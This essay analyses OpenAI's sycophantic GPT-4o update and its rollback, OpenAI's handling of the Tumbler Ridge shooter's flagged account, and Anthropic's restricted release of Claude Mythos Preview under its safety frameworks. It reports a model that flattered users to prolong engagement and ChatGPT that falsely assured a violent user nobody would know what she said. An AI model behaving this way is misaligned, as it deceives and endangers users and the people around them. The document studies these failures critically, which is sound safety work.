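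The two accounts differ on what the testers said. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if staff discussed the problem on Slack but never recorded it as a test result.

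The order of events is also unclear. OpenAI lists the vibe checks before the A/B test, but the reporters place the Model Behavior team's verdict after it. If the reporters are right, the team had to argue against a result the product managers already had.

OpenAI had some reason to be cautious about the objection. An update combines many small changes, experienced testers may dislike a style that users welcome, and a company that stopped for every vague doubt would release very little. But Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* contrasts the missing test with OpenAI's public promise of "rigorous measurement" and argues that the company released the update prematurely.

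Staff could have tested this doubt with fairly little effort. Suppose they had written 200 prompts containing bad plans or false beliefs, and the old model had endorsed 20% of them and the new one 40%. The standard error of that difference is about 4.5 percentage points, so a gap of 20 points would have been clear evidence that the new model was more sycophantic. Anthropic had already developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

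OpenAI said it had paid too little attention to such harms because people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. But some of its staff had studied the danger long before. In 2020, users of Replika, a companion app that ran on OpenAI's technology, became attached to their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the underlying model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her tests show that the company knew of this kind of harm, but they involved a much older model, so they do not show that anyone predicted the fault of April 2025.

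### The rollback and the promises

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it started to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The software developer Simon Willison found OpenAI's first statement thin but praised the longer one, comparing it to a good outage postmortem, though for a bug in a model's personality (Willison, 2025). In the longer statement, OpenAI promised to block launches over hallucination, deception, or problems with reliability or personality, even if the only evidence was indirect measurements or testers' impressions and A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy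 evaluations, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model, and its *GPT-5 system card* listed lower sycophancy among the main improvements. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the launch, reports the card's results. On a fixed set of prompts, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. So OpenAI had started to measure flattery in live traffic, as well as whether users liked the answers. *GPT-5s Are Alive* welcomes the improvement but warns that training against obvious flattery may produce a subtler kind that users don't notice.

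OpenAI also reorganised the team that had objected. Ammon News' *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT's personality*, a repost of a TechCrunch report, says the roughly 14 researchers of the Model Behavior team joined the larger Post Training team, which improves models after their initial training. This brought them closer to the people who could correct a fault, and they now reported to the head of the group whose work they had been judging.

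### Measuring distress among users

Tests for users in distress took longer. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company was still working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress when it launched GPT-5 in August. In September it announced a 120-day plan, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Under the plan, OpenAI had begun to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models, which it said applied safety guidelines more consistently. It updated the default model on 3 October, and on 27 October it published test results for the update and estimates of how many users showed signs of distress.

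| | Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users with possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Number of people, at 800 million weekly users | 560,000 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Drop in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
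| Acceptable answers in automated tests, previous and updated GPT-5 | 27% and 92% | 77% and 91% | 50% and 97% |

(For suicide, the share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs. One person can appear in more than one column.)

OpenAI led its announcement with a larger figure, a drop of 65% to 80% in responses that fell short of its standards. That figure is an estimate for ordinary traffic and compares the new model with the GPT-5 of mid-August. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o on deliberately difficult conversations, so their results are more relevant for judging GPT-4o. The results suggest that the new model was a real improvement but still gave more than half as many undesired answers as GPT-4o in such conversations in two of the three areas, and a little under half as many in the third.

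The 27% score is also relevant to the promise about blocking. It shows that OpenAI had released a model with a weakness that its later test easily detected, although the test cases were hard, so the score doesn't mean that the earlier GPT-5 failed most people in a crisis. OpenAI announced its new standard tests for emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies nearly six months after the rollback and published no pass mark for either.

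The prevalence figures don't measure how the April update affected users, because OpenAI's safety team produced them from conversations after the release of GPT-5. The company has published no comparable estimate for the spring. Mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. That range includes people who might be vulnerable, whereas OpenAI counted those who showed signs in a particular week.

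The product team still had its own targets. In October 2025, according to four employees, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Staff therefore had to apply OpenAI's new tests while under pressure to increase the same kind of usage that had counted in favour of HH. OpenAI did not name any launch in 2025 that it had stopped because of a model's personality.

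### Whether the quick reversal limited the harm

OpenAI can fairly reply that it found the fault and withdrew the update within days. Most users had the update for less than a week, and the company didn't wait for proof of injury before acting. Software companies accept that some faults will pass every test, so they prepare to restore an older version quickly. By that standard, the product team handled HH well once the complaints arrived.

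The main difficulty with this reply is that the rollback did not remove the problem. OpenAI restored GG, a version it had released in late March, which may well have been more balanced than HH, as the company said. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lost recent gains in maths, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default until August.

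The first warnings had also come before HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded them to a few colleagues and asked them to investigate. The company's investigations team might have found more such cases, but it was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and had not yet begun searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. The complaints in April were easier to act on because many people made them publicly at the same time, while someone who believes that a chatbot has uncovered a great secret has no reason to complain.

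The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases are serious evidence that something was wrong, but they don't show how often such crises happened or isolate the effect of HH. Some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would have had a crisis anyway.

The best-known death is that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide on 11 April 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* (2025). The update rolled out about two weeks later, so HH cannot have contributed to his death. His parents blame GPT-4o more generally, including its tendency to flatter, and in their complaint they call the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" (Fortune, 2025).

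OpenAI denies this. In a court filing described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported risk factors dating from years before he used it. It also argued that he had misused the service and broken its terms. A product-safety engineer who followed Guide 51 would still ask whether the company could have foreseen that misuse. OpenAI filed the full transcripts under seal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, so the public can't use them to settle what happened. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, which are common among the heaviest users.

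Other families and users have sued since. In February 2026, a judge granted a petition to coordinate the California cases, and San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) listed twelve. The plaintiffs said in the petition that the first eight cases, five of them about deaths, all concerned GPT-4o and harm in or after April 2025. By December 2026 the number had reached 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The total is a poor measure of the April update's effects because it includes later events, such as the death of a 15-year-old in April 2026.

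In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency. OpenAI's postmortem supports a less deliberate explanation, that staff misread approval as a sign of quality. The families in the California cases may not have to prove that OpenAI intended to manipulate users if the court treats ChatGPT as a defectively designed product. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, to which the stricter rules of product liability would not apply.

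## Trust and safety: OpenAI's decision not to report the Tumbler Ridge account to police

In June 2025, OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She had been describing gun violence to the chatbot. Some employees wanted to warn the Canadian police, but the company decided against it. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school and injured about two dozen people before killing herself.

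Trust-and-safety teams usually report their work in aggregate measures such as prevalence, but the outcome here depended on a single account, which OpenAI's staff had found eight months before the attack. Survivors, bereaved families, the local school district and the provincial government have since filed 41 lawsuits. No court has yet decided whether their allegations are true.

### From the flag to the second account

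The two sides agree on the outline of events. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, gave the company's version in writing to Canada's minister for AI sixteen days after the shooting. The main source for the internal debate is a Wall Street Journal report, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*.

| Step | Question | Who answered | Answer |
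|---|---|---|---|
| Automated flag, June 2025 | Does this conversation look like a violation? | Software | Yes |
| Human review | Did the user break a rule? | Reviewers | Yes |
| Internal debate | Is this person dangerous? | About a dozen staff | Some thought so and urged a report |
| Ban, June 2025 | Should she keep the account? | OpenAI | No |
| Referral decision | Does the evidence justify telling the police? | Management | No |
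| Second account | Is this a user whom OpenAI has already banned? | A detection system | It missed her |

The software flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to one of the lawsuits that Michigan Public (2026) describes. A label like this sorts text by subject and doesn't mean that anyone had found a real plan. A thriller writer's conversations might receive the same label.

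O'Leary says the human reviewers had to decide whether the user had violated OpenAI's policies and whether the account warranted a referral to the police. The policy question is much easier because the conversation contains nearly all the evidence. Whether a person is dangerous depends on things a chatbot company mostly can't see, such as whether there are guns in the house, what the person has done before, and what friends and teachers have noticed. A reviewer who believes someone is dangerous still has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to involve the police.

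According to The Decoder, about a dozen employees discussed the messages. Some saw them as warning signs of real violence and urged senior management to contact the Canadian police. OpenAI confirmed in an email quoted in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) that it had considered alerting the authorities. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which investigated the shooting, confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack.

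OpenAI's decision to ban the account but not report it was not necessarily inconsistent, because it's reasonable to demand more evidence for a police report than for a ban. A mistaken report can bring armed officers to the home of a teenager who was writing a story, and nobody can undo that, whereas a mistaken ban only takes away a chatbot account, which the company can restore.

If a danger is real but not yet urgent, someone has to check again later. But after the ban, OpenAI could notice a change only if the user came back and its software recognised her, and no one else knew there was anything to watch because OpenAI had told no one outside the company. She did come back, with a new account. O'Leary says the company has a system for detecting banned users who do this, but that it discovered her new account only after her name became public. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT's last message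 to her came on the day of the attack, in a conversation titled "School Shooting Timing", according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

### What "imminent and credible" required

A referral threshold is the evidence a company requires before it reports a user to the police. OpenAI has described its threshold in two ways. A spokeswoman told the Journal that a report would have required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", while O'Leary wrote that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning". These are different tests, because a person can pose a high risk of violence without having planned any. O'Leary did not define "credible" or "imminent".

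In ordinary use, a threat is credible if there is good reason to think that the person means it and could carry it out. It is imminent if the violence is likely to happen soon. Three details help a reviewer judge both:

- **Target:** a named person or place suggests that the user has moved from a general fantasy to a particular act.
- **Means:** access to a weapon makes the act possible.
- **Timing:** a date, or a condition such as "when term starts", shows how soon it might happen.

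O'Leary mentions these details when explaining how OpenAI later loosened its criteria, which implies that their absence had counted against a referral. She doesn't say whether the old rule required all three.

Timing is the hardest of the three to apply in this case. Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after the ban, so a reviewer in June 2025 who concluded that violence was not imminent may have been right. A threshold that requires imminence will miss some future killers even when staff apply it correctly. Such a threshold works best for organisations that keep in touch with the person, as a doctor might, and can act if the situation gets worse.

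### How high the threshold should be

OpenAI bases its case for a high threshold on privacy. O'Leary wrote that the company has to protect the privacy of the vast majority who use its tools responsibly, and described referrals as complex decisions that weigh users' privacy against public safety. People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, including violent thoughts they will never act on. If they expected a company to pass these thoughts to the police, some would stop confiding in the chatbot, which could then no longer point them to help. Police visits can also be dangerous, especially for people in a mental-health crisis.

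British Columbia argues the opposite in its lawsuit. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, quotes the province's claim that "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". This is uncertain, because the police would have had to find grounds to act and then keep Van Rootselaar away from guns for eight months. But they could have combined OpenAI's information with other evidence. The Decoder reports that she had allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on the gaming platform Roblox. Each company might reasonably have judged its own evidence too weak, but an investigator with both pieces would have been much more worried. OpenAI's staff had also already read the conversations, so a referral would have widened an existing intrusion into her privacy.

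In a hypothetical year, reviewers examine 10,000 accounts for violent talk, and 5 of those users will go on to attempt a serious attack. A strict rule that requires a target, means and timing would lead to 50 referrals, including 2 of the 5. A looser rule would lead to 2,000 referrals, including 4 of the 5. Under the looser rule, the company would report two more future attackers, but also 1,948 more people who would not have attacked anyone.

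Whether that is worth it depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that a user will attack, s the chance that a report prevents the attack, H the harm of an attack and C the harm of a needless report. A referral does more good than harm if

p × s × H > (1 − p) × C

For the extra 1,950 accounts, p averages about 0.1%. If an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a needless report and the police prevent half the attacks they hear about, p has to exceed about 0.2%, so the extra referrals do more harm than good. If an attack is 3,000 times as bad, the required p falls to about 0.07% and the extra referrals are worth making. Most people would probably put the ratio for a school shooting higher still, which favours the looser rule. However, s may fall as the number of reports grows. If the police could follow up so few of the 2,000 reports that they prevented only one attack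 in ten, p would have to exceed about 0.3% even with a ratio of 3,000.

So two reviewers can agree about how dangerous a user is and still disagree about whether to call the police. O'Leary gave no figures for how many accounts OpenAI reviews or refers, so outsiders can't tell where on this scale the company was. Edelson PC's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* raises a similar question about how many other such cases the company has known of. The law firm represents the Tumbler Ridge families and has an interest in the answer, but the number would be useful to anyone trying to set a threshold.

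Companies currently choose the threshold themselves. In *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, says that nobody examines the companies' safety systems except the people who profit from them. He contrasts this with a legal requirement to report violent threats. Such a requirement would remove the commercial interest from the decision, but lawmakers would still have to choose between something like the 50 referrals and the 2,000. A company that faced penalties only for failing to report would also tend to report too much.

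### The revised criteria

In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary said that OpenAI had already changed its criteria. It had begun working "several months ago" with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement, who now help to assess difficult cases. The company had also made the criteria more flexible, because a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. She wrote that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025 if it discovered the account today.

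This is the company's most informative statement about the case. The evidence from June 2025 had not changed, so a different result must come from a different rule or from people applying the rule differently. The statement suggests that the old rule was too narrow for a case like this one, but it isn't an admission that staff broke that rule. Sam Altman later wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

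Hindsight makes the statement a less reliable test of the new criteria. Anyone who knows that a user killed eight people will find the warning signs in her messages convincing. A better test would be to mix the account with several hundred others from the same period, remove the names, and ask reviewers who didn't know the outcome which ones they would refer. If they picked out this account along with half of the rest, the new criteria would be sensitive but would lead OpenAI to refer many harmless people to the police.

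If OpenAI loosened its criteria several months before late February, it probably did so before the shooting. The banned account would then have qualified for a referral while Van Rootselaar was still alive, if someone had looked at it again. O'Leary doesn't mention any review of old cases under the new rules. Reviewing every banned account would take a lot of work, but the company could have limited the search to accounts its own staff had once wanted to report.

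O'Leary also promised that OpenAI would set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, periodically reassess the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence, and direct users in distress to support in their own country or region. The company would improve its detection of banned users who return, giving priority to the most dangerous. This last change may matter most for cases like this one, since a referral to police in June 2025 would have covered only what the user had written by then.

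### Who rejected the referral

The lawsuits allege more than the Journal reported about who made the decision and why. Their central claim, according to Bond, is that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team recommended a referral and the global affairs team overruled it. Global affairs handles public relations, public policy and political relationships, and is led by Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, responded for OpenAI. A court motion described by EconoTimes contains further denials.

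| Disputed point | What plaintiffs allege | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' conclusion | The user posed a credible threat and the company should tell the RCMP | Reviewers did not identify "credible and imminent planning" |
| Who decided | Lehane or someone under him, with Altman's approval | Neither Lehane nor Altman took part in the decision |
| Motive | Protecting the company's image and valuation | Publicity, politics and valuation played no part |
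| Reporting lines | Lehane and Altman approve decisions on referrals | The investigations team and the legal department report to Kwon |

One of the complaints makes the allegation about Lehane only "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it to be true but does not know it first-hand. Kwon called it "absolutely false", but in the statement Bond quotes, he does not say who made the decision or whether investigators had recommended a referral. If Kwon is right about the reporting lines, the decision may have stayed within his own part of the company, where lawyers and investigators both work.

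Plaintiffs have also given different accounts of the recommendation. An early lawsuit alleged that approximately 12 employees had reviewed the posts and found "an imminent risk of serious harm to others", according to IBTimes UK. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that later filings give the number as two. The Journal reported that some of about a dozen employees wanted to call the police. These accounts could be consistent if two investigators made a formal recommendation and a larger group discussed it. An amended complaint of 8 December alleged that the company rejected the recommendation twice, according to EconoTimes.

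The people who had read the conversations apparently could not decide alone whether to report the account. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's policy lets human reviewers bring in the police when there is an immediate risk of serious physical harm. In this case, staff took the question to senior management. That may be a sensible precaution for a step with such serious consequences, but it means the final judgement could rest with someone who had read only a summary.

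### The lawsuits and the unsealed conversations

The family of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom the shooter severely injured, first sued in Canada. They withdrew that case when seven families filed in California in April 2026 (Knight, 2026, *Seven Tumbler Ridge families file lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). The seven families blame both the failure to report and GPT-4o itself, the model whose flattery OpenAI had tried to correct in April 2025. Thirty witnesses and survivors sued in September. The province's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new cases, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). The province filed its own suit later that month.

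OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account worked in California. In November, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all 41 cases. It argued that it had no duty to warn the police and that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots as it covers books and video games.

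The duty-to-warn argument is more relevant to trust-and-safety teams. Mark Stacey, whose wife was the education assistant killed at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. According to McIntyre, OpenAI replied that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That is true, but a company's staff may still, like a therapist, be the only people who know about a threat. However, a therapist knows the patient and is trained to assess danger, while a reviewer may know only an account name and some text.

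OpenAI also refused to give the shooter's ChatGPT conversations to the provincial government, and then asked the court to keep them sealed. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected a blanket seal on 3 December, for reasons set out in The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law and the police investigation, but neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, and nobody in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest. The company had also failed to show that the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of people's electronic messages, applies to ChatGPT. Corley allowed the parties to withhold advice about making weapons and explosives. Her ruling concerns access to court records about a dead attacker, so it doesn't settle when a company may report a living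 user who has not hurt anyone.

The court released the material on 8 December. *Barbie with a body count* (Johnson, 2026) quotes messages from the spring of 2025, before the ban, in which Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT that she thought about carrying out a mass-casualty attack. She said she enjoyed such thoughts and sometimes considered acting on them, but added "I just haven't". In other exchanges she said she had access to firearms, asked whether she should carry out a shooting at West Edmonton Mall, and later wrote that she was going to do it. She also discussed a high-rise building in Calgary.

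These messages bear directly on OpenAI's threshold because they contain possible targets, a means and a statement of intent. However, the reported passages give no date for an attack, and she eventually chose a different place. It is still unclear which of the messages the reviewers saw in June 2025. If the exchange about the mall came before the ban, OpenAI will find it hard to defend its conclusion that there was no credible planning. If she wrote it from the second account, it points more to a failure of the system that should have recognised her.

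ChatGPT's replies also conflicted with OpenAI's rules. According to the complaint, it told her "I'm not calling the cops" and agreed that she could tell it anything without anyone knowing. This reassurance was false, because OpenAI's reviewers could read flagged conversations and report them, and the model had no part in that process. It may also have encouraged a user whom the trust-and-safety team would have wanted to discourage.

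According to EconoTimes, OpenAI claims that the model declined more than 1,800 of her prompts and urged people to seek professional help in more than 500 messages, and that more than 10,000 messages contain no reference to the school or to any plaintiff. The lack of references to the school supports the argument that nobody could have identified the victims in advance. The refusals show that the model's safeguards worked at least part of the time. But if many of them concerned violence, they also help the plaintiffs, because so many refusals should have made the user stand out.

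### Whether staff disagreed about risk or about evidence

The staff who discussed this account all seem to have had the same harm in mind, that the user would shoot people. In the earlier example of the chatbot that gave wrong doses of medicine, the teams meant different harms by "risk". On the public evidence, the staff here more likely disagreed about how much proof to require before calling the police. O'Leary's statement that the same account would now qualify supports this reading.

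It is unclear whether the investigators found the threat imminent. Bond quotes the plaintiffs' claim that they found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people", with no mention of timing. In a statement reported by CP24 (2026), the plaintiffs' Vancouver law firm made the stronger claim of "a credible threat of imminent gun violence". If the investigators found only that the threat was credible, management could have accepted their findings and still decided that the company's rule did not allow a report. The disagreement would then have been about whether a danger several months away counts as a reportable risk, which is partly a matter of definition. If the investigators also found the threat imminent, management either rejected their assessment of the evidence or set aside the company's own rule.

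The plaintiffs allege that executives refused to report the account because doing so might embarrass OpenAI or lower its valuation. If that is true, the executives were weighing a risk to the company against the investigators' concern about a risk to other people. Kwon and the company's lawyers deny the allegation, and no document made public so far proves it. The best evidence would be the investigators' written recommendation and whatever reasons management gave for rejecting it. The public may never see those records if the court grants OpenAI's motion to dismiss, which EconoTimes reports it will hear on 11 February 2027.

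## Frontier safety: Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Frontier-safety teams judge a model's abilities, usually before anyone has tried to do harm with it, whereas OpenAI's reviewers could read the teenager's own messages when they argued about how dangerous she was. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a long safety assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model it had trained, and announced that it would not offer the model to the general public, mainly because of the model's skill at hacking. Anthropic's main safety policy had not set a threshold for hacking.

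### From a severe harm to a decision

A frontier safety framework is a company's written procedure for identifying dangerous models and deciding what to do about them. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities.

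Most of the frameworks use roughly the same steps to turn a risk into a decision. The table shows these steps for one risk, the production of known chemical and biological weapons, as described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview.

| Step | Question | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a severe harm | What outcome must the company prevent? | An attack with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
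| Describe the route | Who would cause it, and how? | People with basic technical training, using the model's help |
| Set a threshold | How much help is too much? | "Significant" help in making or obtaining a weapon and using it |
| Test the model | Can it give that help? | Hard to be confident; it can give specific, useful information |
| Judge the safeguards | What stands between the user and the harm? | Filters that check conversations in real time, limits on access, security for the model's weights |
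| Decide | Is the remaining risk acceptable? | Risk "very low but not negligible" |

The tests didn't show whether the model had crossed the threshold, so Anthropic applied the safeguards. The company points out that the exact answer matters less once strong safeguards are in place.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not meet the threshold for new kinds of weapons, but this result depended on how staff interpreted the threshold. The April wording covered a model that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Anthropic conceded that, read very literally, this described Mythos Preview and many other models, because they already made such teams more productive in general. It interpreted the threshold as requiring a much larger change, such as a team would get from continuous access to a world-leading expert. Specialists who tested the model found it strong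 at combining published knowledge but weak at judging which new ideas were feasible. In a separate trial, biology PhD graduates used it to plan catastrophic scenarios, and every plan had critical flaws.

The company said it would probably revise the wording to match its intentions, and it did so on 26 May. The threshold now describes a model that could replace the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. The old wording was probably too broad to be useful if many existing models met it. Still, anyone who applied it literally in April would have reached a different result from the company.

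### What three companies track

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December. The table compares it with the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks that METR quotes. The last row's entries for those two companies draw on the comparison by Ziosi and colleagues.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
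| Document | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) |
| Tracked risks | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated machine-learning research; misalignment |
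| Lowest threshold for weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Meaningful help to novices in creating known threats | Help to people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
| Baseline for that help | Tools available in 2023 | Tools available in 2021 | No generative AI |
| After a model crosses a threshold | The company's own planned safeguards, plus stricter recommendations for the whole industry | "High": safeguards before release. "Critical": safeguards during development too | Safeguards, without which the model may pose a heightened risk |
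| Who is responsible | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group | AGI Safety Council |

(Misalignment means that a model pursues aims or uses means that its developers and users did not intend.)

The clearest difference is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind set thresholds for hacking and Anthropic doesn't. METR listed cyber operations among the threats that Anthropic's policy covered in 2025, but none of the current policy's four thresholds concerns cyberattacks. OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control.

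The companies also define severe harm differently. Anthropic means the worst things that advanced AI might do, such as threatening human existence or destabilising global systems, and does not quantify it. Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then looks for the smallest set of abilities each would need. OpenAI writes a threat model for every category it tracks, and its Safety Advisory Group approves each one. All three approaches leave out a lot of harm that happens to one person at a time.

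An older baseline makes a threshold easier to reach, because a model adds more to the tools available in 2021 than to those available in 2023. All three baselines in the table stay fixed when another company releases a dangerous model.

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) were stricter, committing the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The third version, which Anthropic (2026) released on 24 February, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations if other developers do not. It reasons that if a careful developer paused, the least careful ones might set the pace.

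### Whether the policy required the restriction

Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available inside the company on the day it released the new policy. It had first spent 24 hours reviewing whether the model might damage internal systems, its first review of this kind. In later testing, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploited them without human guidance. Anthropic concluded that the same skill would help attackers if everyone had access to the model. It therefore offered the model only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

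Anthropic restricted the model because of a separate judgement about cyberattacks, not because its Responsible Scaling Policy required it to. In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic wrote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The company had assessed Mythos Preview under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect five days before the announcement. The assessment covered known weapons, novel weapons, misalignment and automated research, and Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It also judged that the risk from novel weapons would stay low if it released the model to everyone. The policy changes that Anthropic has logged since April do not include removing a threshold for hacking.

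The footnote also leaves open the possibility that Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which it has for legal purposes, influenced the decision. That framework defines catastrophic risk to include more than 50 deaths in a single incident or $1 billion of damage. A serious attack on widely used software could exceed the damage threshold. However, Anthropic does not mention the framework when it explains why it restricted the model.

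Anthropic's first big release decision under the new policy was not based on the policy, which suggests that the policy's thresholds had missed a serious danger. But staff noticed the danger, and the company gave up a general release that its rules allowed. Anthropic has also said that it considers risks other than catastrophic ones important. A framework that covers a few extreme harms can be useful even if there are other reasons to hold a model back.

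Outsiders have little against which to check a judgement made separately from the policy. For the risks in the policy, Anthropic explains the procedure: specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. On hacking, it wrote only that "we decided" to release the model to a small number of partners. It had not published a level of hacking ability at which it would restrict a model, so it had no published level for lifting the restriction either.

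OpenAI would have had to treat the same model differently. Anthropic's description of Mythos Preview comes close to OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which covers finding and exploiting unknown flaws without human guidance. The model would probably have reached at least the "High" level, which requires safeguards before any release. Those safeguards might have been filters and monitoring, so reaching a formal threshold would not necessarily have kept the model from the public.

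Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a discussion of the risks when it releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that the company missed the deadline. Part of the argument concerns when a model that only selected partners could use counts as "publicly deployed".

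### The size of the jump and the June release

Anthropic had a commercial interest in describing its model as exceptionally powerful, so an outside view is useful. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

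This partly supports Anthropic's caution. Defenders can often repair a flaw as soon as they know where it is, but attackers also need to exploit it, so a jump in exploitation helps attackers more than an equal jump in discovery would. Epoch's estimate also suggests that other developers would have comparable models by about November 2026 if they stayed on the trend, so the restriction could give the partners until then to repair their software.

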